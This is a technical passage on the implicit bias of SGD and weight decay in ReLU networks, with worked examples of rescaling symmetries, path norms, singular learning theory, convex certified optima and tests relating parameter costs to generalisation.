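*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) studies the first order of limits, with fixed weight decay and vanishing noise. It adds random noise to SGD in a network with one hidden layer and lets the width go to infinity. The incoming weights and biases then line up along finitely many directions. Neurons with the same direction act as a single neuron, so the infinitely wide network computes the same function as a finite one.

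The number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups, including leaving them all on one side. For ten inputs in general position in the plane, P = 46, so at most 91 neurons remain. For 100 training examples with ten features each, the bound is about 3.5 × 10¹³, whereas the smallest minimum-norm fit with unpenalised biases has at most 100 neurons. But the bound on the number of directions applies to the result of a training procedure, and it holds for any amount of weight decay. Any two of the remaining neurons differ in sign (positive, zero or negative) on at least one training input.

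The collapse is consistent with the representation cost when biases are penalised. For example, if there are two training examples with target 2, at x = −10 and x = 10, computing the constant function 2 without an output bias costs 2, but two neurons with folds at −0.1 and 0.1 fit the same data at a cost of 0.40. Liang and colleagues prove that the solution can fold only at −0.1 and 0.1. If both inputs were less than 1 from the origin, the solution would be a straight line.

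They do not prove that the training result converges to a single limit as the noise vanishes. The theorem covers every limit that the training results approach along some sequence of noise levels decreasing to zero. The result about weight directions also assumes a stronger form of convergence.

### Small fibres against large fibres

Unlike batch gradients, Langevin noise pushes parameters along the fibres as well as across them. Menon, Stromme and Vacher (2026), in *On the implicit regularization of Langevin dynamics with projected noise*, therefore weaken or remove the noise along the fibres. They prove that this has the same effect as keeping equal noise in all directions and adding a drift towards fibres of smaller volume.

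A circle of radius 1 shows why. A step of 0.1 along its tangent ends 1.005 from the centre, so noise along the circle pushes the parameters outwards on average. Without that noise there is no outward push, so the parameters drift inwards compared with ordinary Langevin dynamics.

For a model that depends on a square matrix M only through MMᵀ, the volume of a fibre is proportional to the product of √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) over all pairs of singular values. With three singular values of 1, the product is 2.83. With singular values of 1.7, 0.3 and 0.14, which have the same sum of squares, it is 0.98. The drift therefore favours matrices close to low rank.

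The theorem requires symmetries that preserve distances, such as rotations, so it does not cover rescaling. It also requires the initial distribution to have the same symmetry. Menon and colleagues expect that removing all the noise along the fibres divides the long-run density by the fibre's volume, but they do not prove it.

Equal noise gives more weight to large fibres, relative to small ones, than projected noise does. But whether either kind of noise favours some functions over others depends on how we measure functions. Take f(x) = (v² + w²)x, whose fibres are circles of radius r, and suppose that the loss is the same on all of them. Equal noise spreads the parameters evenly over the plane, so a ring at r = 2 is twice as probable as a ring of the same width at r = 1. Fully projected noise would make the two rings equally probable. If we measure functions by their slope r² instead of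 by r, equal noise gives every slope the same density, and projected noise favours small slopes. Only the relative difference between the two kinds of noise is independent of the scale.

For the product a = vw, with functions measured by their slope, the assumptions about how training selects parameters give very different preferences:

| How the parameters are selected | Weight of slope 1 relative to slope 6 |
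|---|---|
| Standard normal weights, best setting in each fibre | 148 |
| Standard normal weights, whole fibre | 338 |
| Equal noise in all directions, vanishing weight decay | 1 |
| Gradient noise, settings near balance | 6 |

### Most probable parameters and most probable functions

The first row of the table corresponds to weight decay. If the weights have a normal prior distribution, minimising the loss plus the sum of their squares finds the most probable parameters, but these need not give the most probable function. Suppose that the slope of a line is e^θ and that θ has a standard normal distribution. The most probable θ is 0, which gives a slope of 1. But the density of the slope peaks at e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, because the same change in θ changes a small slope less than a large one, which raises the density at small slopes.

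Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, point out that a suitable change of parameters can make any setting the most probable one. They therefore search for the most probable function directly. This requires a measure of distance between functions, which they base on the outputs over a chosen distribution of inputs. The resulting density of functions is high where the outputs barely respond to the parameters. In a neural network, it can be infinite at settings where some parameters have no effect, even if the fit is poor. They modified the objective to avoid this, and found flatter minima and better generalisation.

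### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, measures how quickly the volume around the perfect fits shrinks as we tighten the limit on the loss. The volume with loss below ε is roughly proportional to ε^κ, sometimes times a power of log(1/ε). The exponent κ is the learning coefficient. Here are three losses on the square where v and w lie between −1 and 1:

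| Loss | Perfect fits | Area with loss below 0.0001 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v² + w² | One point | 0.0003 | 1 |
| w² | A line | 0.04 | ½ |
| v²w² | Two crossing lines | 0.22 | ½, with a factor of log(1/ε) |

The last loss is for the product vw with target 0. The lines v = 0 and w = 0 cross at the origin, where neither parameter has any effect to first order, and this gives the extra logarithmic factor.

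In an ordinary statistical model, the learning coefficient κ is half the number of parameters. Directions along a fibre do not count. The ReLU network with 13 parameters has 10 directions that change the function at an identifiable setting, so κ is 5 there if there are enough different inputs. With n training examples, the Bayesian probability of a region is roughly proportional to n^(−κ) times a factor for how well the region fits. Among regions that fit equally well, the one with the lowest κ holds most of the probability as n grows.

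Smooth invertible changes of the parameters, including rescaling, leave κ unchanged, so κ avoids the main objection to flatness. But the theory needs a prior or a bounded region to keep the volumes finite, and it describes Bayesian sampling, not SGD. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would approximate such sampling if its gradient noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction. A network with continuous symmetries can't meet this condition exactly, because the noise has no component along the fibres.

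## Checking a claimed function bias in a trained network

Someone who trains a network and finds that its weights are small may conclude that it has learned a simple function. This conclusion can be wrong for several reasons. The weights may still be much larger than the function requires, training may have stopped well above the minimum of the objective, or the weight size a function requires may have little to do with its predictions on new data.

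### Balance

The simplest check is to compare the norm of the weights with the lowest norm that rescaling can reach. Take a ReLU network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and no biases, and let the parameter cost be half the sum of squared weights:

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Cost | Cost after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 0.2 | 12.52 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
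| 3 | (0, 0.1) | −5 | 12.51 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 26.03 | 2.5 |

Balancing neuron 1 changes its incoming weights to (0.6, 0.8) and its outgoing weight to 1. The raw norm is more than ten times the smallest value it could take for this function. When the gap is this large, the norm mainly reflects where in the fibre training ended.

Even 2.5 is higher than the representation cost. Neurons 2 and 3 point in the same direction and together compute 0.5·ReLU(x₂), so merging them lowers the cost to its minimum, 1.5. Such duplicates may be common, since effective width collapse predicts that many neurons will share a direction.

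In a deeper network, balancing one layer can unbalance the next, because the two share a weight matrix. In *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019) therefore repeatedly go through the layers, balancing each neuron in turn. They prove that this converges to the unique rescaling with the lowest norm. For a chain of three weights, 8, 1 and 1, the sum of squares falls from 66 to 13.7 after one pass and approaches 12, where every weight is 2. In convolutional networks the unit to balance is a channel, as *PathProx* (2022) explains. Stock and colleagues' method handles skip connections only if they have trainable weights.

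Without weight decay, we should expect a gap. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) shows that gradient flow preserves the differences between squared layer norms, and common initialisations are unbalanced. For example, if each weight has variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer, a neuron in a hidden layer of 500 that feeds ten outputs starts with squared incoming weights summing to about 2 and squared outgoing weights summing to about 0.04. The total is 3.6 times what a balanced neuron would need to compute the same function.

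Weight decay removes the imbalance only gradually. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, derives the same e^(−2λt) decay for ReLU neurons as for attention matrices when the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of squares. With λ = 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, halving the imbalance takes about 6,900 steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, it takes about 690,000 steps, so a network trained with weight decay may still be far from balanced.

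Measurements fit this picture. In *Synaptic balancing* (2021), networks of 256 neurons trained with a penalty on squared weights tended towards balance. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) tracked the ratio of the current norm to the lowest norm as a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Its rescaling method gave better balance and higher test accuracy than ordinary training. The finished network's better balance cannot itself explain the higher accuracy, because balancing a finished network does not change its predictions.

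The check has no meaning for weights followed by a normalisation layer, where the lowest norm is zero for every function.

### Quantities that rescaling leaves unchanged

Another approach replaces the norm with a quantity that rescaling does not change. One such quantity is the product of the weights along a path from an input to the output. Rescaling a neuron on the path multiplies one of these weights by c and divides the next by c, so the product stays the same. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, collect the products for all paths, including those that start at a bias, in one vector. Together with the signs of the weights, this vector determines the function. The signs are necessary because ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) both have the path product 1.

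The path norm is usually defined as the sum of the absolute values of these products. In the three-neuron network, the paths through neuron 1 contribute 0.6 and 0.8, and those through neurons 2 and 3 contribute 1 and 0.5. The path norm is therefore 2.9, both before and after balancing.

Larger networks have too many paths to list. *Path-conditioned training* puts the number at around 10⁵³ for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) shows that one forward pass is enough to compute the path-norm. We first replace any max-pooling layers with the identity, then replace every weight and bias with its absolute value, set all inputs to 1 and read off the output. In the example this gives 0.2·7 + 1·1 + 5·0.1 = 2.9.

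The path norm also limits how steep the function can be. If no input changes by more than 0.1, the example's output changes by at most 0.29. A more common bound takes the largest sum of absolute incoming weights in each layer and multiplies these sums together. For the original weights, this bound is 7 × 6.2 = 43.4, compared with 2.9 from the path norm, and it falls to 2.9 only after a suitable rescaling.

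Rescaling leaves the path norm unchanged, but the path norm still depends on more than the function. Merging neurons 2 and 3 lowers it from 2.9 to 1.9 without changing any output. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) therefore treats invariance to rescaling as desirable but not necessary for a good measure. The path norm also differs from the quantity that weight decay minimises. Neuron 1 contributes 1.4 to the path norm, the sum of the absolute values of 0.6 and 0.8, but contributes 1 to the quantity minimised by weight decay.

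Researchers have made other measures invariant in the same way. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) bounds how much the function can change when the parameters change, for example through pruning. The bound applies to several families of image networks.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) study PAC-Bayes bounds, which compare a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before training, with a distribution around the trained weights. The more the two distributions differ, the weaker the guarantee on test error. Rescaling the trained weights can make this difference arbitrarily large without changing the network's predictions. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore look for the rescaling that minimizes the difference, and prove that their algorithm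 finds it for the usual Gaussian prior.

In tests on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million, the difference typically shrank by a factor of four and the bounds by a factor of two. Some bounds on the error rate fell from above 100%, where they guarantee nothing, to below it. Comparing distributions of path products directly would give bounds at least as tight, but nobody knows how to compute them, partly because different paths share weights.

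### The rank on the training data

The functional dimension is the highest rank that the matrix of derivatives can have for any choice of inputs. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, study a more local measure, the rank of the same matrix on particular data, such as the training set. They prove that reordering and rescaling neurons leave this rank unchanged, and that at almost every parameter setting it depends only on which neurons are active on which examples.

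The three-neuron network has nine weights. Five directions in weight space leave the function unchanged, three because of rescaling and two because neurons 2 and 3 share a fold, so the rank is at most 4. If all three neurons are active on every training example, the network is linear on the data and the rank is 2.

On MNIST, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues found that the rank on the data fell during training, while the highest rank over all inputs stayed close to the number of parameters. Training therefore moved the network towards parameter settings where small changes can alter its outputs on the data in fewer ways. With corrupted or very random inputs, the rank could stay at its maximum.

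This measure can also differ between parameter settings that produce the same function. After merging neurons 2 and 3, we can give the unused neuron an outgoing weight of 0 and incoming weights (1, 0). The function stays the same, but changing that outgoing weight would now add a fold, which raises the highest possible rank to 5.

### Comparison with a certified optimum

The theory of representation costs describes global minima, so a trained network used to check it should be close to one. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) shows how to compute the global minimum for networks with one hidden layer. Training the weights directly is not a convex problem, mainly because changing a neuron's weights can switch it on or off for an example. But a neuron has only finitely many possible activation patterns, which are the sets of training examples on which it can be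 active. Once the pattern is fixed, the neuron's outputs on the data are linear in its weights.

The convex problem has two weight vectors for each pattern i, uᵢ for neurons with positive outgoing weights and zᵢ for those with negative ones. Let X be the matrix of training inputs, and let Dᵢ set the rows of inactive examples to zero. With weight decay λ‖θ‖², the problem is to minimise

loss(Σ DᵢX(uᵢ − zᵢ)) + 2λ·Σ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖zᵢ‖),

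where each vector must actually produce its pattern. The penalty is the one that balancing gives. A solution u converts back into a neuron with incoming weights u/√‖u‖ and outgoing weight √‖u‖. If the network is wide enough to hold all the non-zero vectors, both problems have the same minimum.

We can test this on the earlier example with target 1 at x = 1, target 2 at x = −1 and λ = 0.1. Without biases, a neuron is active on one example or the other, and the problem becomes

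minimise (u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − 2)² + 0.2(|u₁| + |u₂|).

The solution is u₁ = 0.9 and u₂ = 1.9, the global minimum given earlier. The network stuck at 0.9·ReLU(x) fails the check because its objective is 4.19, compared with 0.58 at the global minimum.

Convexity also gives a test that needs no solver. If width is unlimited, a function is optimal only if adding a small neuron never lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty. The stuck network fails this test because adding a small ReLU(−x) neuron lowers the loss about 20 times as much as it raises the penalty. On larger problems, finding such a neuron proves that a network is not optimal, but failing to find one does not prove that it is.

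The number of patterns limits the exact method. With biases, this number is almost the same as the bound on directions in effective width collapse, which was in the tens of trillions for 100 examples with ten features. For a fixed number of features, the count grows polynomially with the number of examples, but the exponent is the number of features. Some obstacle of this kind is unavoidable. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) cites a proof that training is NP-hard even with a single hidden neuron.

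A common shortcut is to use only a sample of the patterns. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) analyses the quality of this approximation, and *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) develops faster solvers for related convex problems. Leaving out patterns can raise the minimum but never lower it, so even if gradient descent matches the sampled solution, both may still be above the true optimum. *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives a relaxed problem whose minimum is never above the true one at any width. The true optimum therefore lies between the relaxed minimum and the value that gradient descent reaches.

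Comparisons with gradient descent suggest that width matters most for reaching a global minimum. Pilanci and Ergen ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD) from ten random starts on a data set with one input, and it could get stuck in local minima when the network was narrow. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) reports the same for three-layer networks made of parallel sub-networks. SGD tended to get stuck when there were few sub-networks, but all five runs reached the global minimum when there were more. In the 2024 comparison, two earlier convex solvers fell short, ending at slightly higher objectives than SGD with 300 hidden neurons.

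A lower training objective does not guarantee better predictions either. On all six regression data sets, the convex method for three-layer networks reached a lower training objective than SGD, but it had a lower test error on only five.

For networks with a single input, the exact solutions from the section on one hidden layer can replace the solver. Convex versions also exist for convolutional networks and transformers, but they use different penalties, so the optimum they certify may not be the optimum for ordinary weight decay.

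### Rescaling the starting weights

We can experimentally test the claim that the function alone determines the outcome of training. We rescale the initial weights without changing the initial function, train again with the same data order, and compare the two networks' outputs on new inputs. We also repeat the original run with other data orders to measure how much the outputs vary without rescaling. If rescaling changes the outputs by clearly more than that, a penalty that depends only on the function cannot fully describe the training procedure.

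*Path-SGD* (2015) reported an early experiment of this kind on MNIST. SGD performed far worse after a series of random rescalings of a balanced initial network than it did from the balanced start. Two networks that computed the same function could compute very different functions after a single update. The thesis *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) explains that an update can blow up the small weights of an unbalanced network while hardly changing the large ones. This shows that rescaling affects training, but a failed training run is weak evidence about which functions successful training tends to find.

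*Path-conditioned training* uses a single, milder rescaling, intended to make the path products change as evenly as possible under gradient descent. After this rescaling, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD reached a best test accuracy of 80%, compared with 77% from the ordinary start, so the learned function changed. Computing the rescaling took 22% to 103% of the time of one pass through the data. In fully connected networks, the benefit shrank as the learning rate increased.

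In the same experiments, the balancing method of Stock and colleagues, applied after every step, also reached 77%. Stock and colleagues had found that it improved test accuracy, including on ImageNet. The setting with the lowest norm is therefore not always the best one to train from.

Rescaling the initial weights can also change how a trained network is organised internally without changing the function it learns. Wang trained eight neurons to reproduce a single target neuron, starting them all with the same direction and the same contribution to the output. In one run, the relative scale of incoming and outgoing weights was the same for all eight, and they ended up sharing the target equally. In another, one neuron started with a larger outgoing weight and the other seven with larger incoming weights. That neuron learned the target, and the others' contributions vanished.

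Wang proves that both networks converge to the target function if the inputs are normally distributed, the imbalance is large enough and the initial angle to the target is at most 60°. Comparing their outputs would show no effect of rescaling here, but the individual neurons would differ greatly between the two networks.

Both networks also fail the balance check badly. With the imbalance Wang used, each ends with a sum of squared weights of about 256, though a sum of only 2 is enough to represent the target function. Most of the second network's sum comes from its seven silent neurons, because their outgoing weights go to zero but their incoming weights do not.

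Wang also trained eight neurons with different starting directions to fit two target neurons. Changing only the initial scales changed which neurons learned the targets, and the favoured neurons learned them in all 20 random trials of two configurations. When both favoured neurons started closer to the same target, other neurons could keep part of the second target.

Some experiments change more than the position in the fibre. *Get rich quick* (2024) varied the initial variances and learning rates of individual layers. Settings that made early layers learn faster reduced the number of examples needed to learn hierarchical data and shortened the time to grokking in modular arithmetic. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) moved the weights once, at epoch 20 of training on CIFAR-10. Moving to a flatter point lowered the validation loss slightly, and moving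 to a sharper one had no effect. But the moves preserved the loss only on the batch used to compute them, so they may also have changed the function.

### Predicting generalisation

A cost can pass all these checks and still be unrelated to performance on new data. To test the relationship, we need many networks trained with different settings. One way to summarise the results is Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs in which the network with the higher cost also has the larger generalisation gap (test error minus training error), minus the share in which it has the smaller gap.

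Pooling all the networks can be misleading. Suppose two networks trained with small batches have costs of 10 and 12 and gaps of 5% and 4%, and two trained with large batches have costs of 20 and 22 and gaps of 9% and 8%. Four of the six pairs agree with the prediction, so τ is 0.33. But at each batch size, the network with the higher cost has the smaller gap, so the positive correlation comes entirely from the difference in batch size.

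Jiang and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 by also looking at each training setting separately. They compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Many norm-based measures did poorly, and some were negatively correlated with generalisation. In the same year, Dziugaite and colleagues judged measures by their worst result across training conditions rather than their average result. By that standard, no measure they tested did better than chance.

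There is less evidence for transformers, and it concerns sharpness more than norms. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay values and optimisers. Ordinary sharpness did not reliably predict the gap between test and training loss. With AdamW, the correlation was strongly negative, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. Rescaling the parameters can change sharpness as well as norms, so this result does not rule out a relationship between the gap and a measure properly translated into function space.

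A further difficulty is that varying weight decay also changes the effective learning rate. To show that smaller norms improve generalisation, an experiment would have to match the effective learning rates, just as Liu and colleagues matched the training loss.

A theoretical bound on the gap is a different kind of evidence. Gonon and colleagues computed their path-norm bound for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and found it about 30 orders of magnitude too large. Pruning the network lowered the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude. A bound this loose could still rank networks correctly, but only a correlation study can show whether it does. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) proves a bound for transformers that adds up separate terms for different types of weight matrix in each layer. This bound also needs a correlation study to show whether it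 ranks networks correctly.

### Large models

The balance check is the easiest to apply to a large language model. For an attention head without normalised queries and keys, it compares half the sum of the squared entries of the query and key matrices with the nuclear norm of their product. It needs only the trained weights, and Kobayashi and colleagues ran it on a 7-billion-parameter model. It also covers the invertible-matrix symmetry that Zhao and colleagues describe, whereas rescaling individual neurons does not.

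Many recent models have gated feedforward layers, which multiply the output of one linear map by the activated output of another and combine the results with a third matrix. Multiplying a row of the map without the activation by c and dividing the matching column of the third matrix by c leaves the layer's function unchanged. Rescaling the activated map in this way generally does change the function, because the activation is usually a smooth function instead of ReLU.

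| Check | Example | Main obstacle at larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Attention in a 7-billion-parameter language model | Normalisation layers |
| Path norm | ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Does not cover attention |
| Optimised PAC-Bayes bound | Image classifier with 5.2 million parameters | Needs the rescaling symmetry of ReLU |
| Rank on the data | MNIST networks | One gradient per output and example |
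| Certified optimum | Networks with one hidden layer | Number of activation patterns |
| Rescaling and retraining | Image classifiers on CIFAR-10 | A full training run per rescaling |
| Correlation with generalisation | GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | Many training runs |
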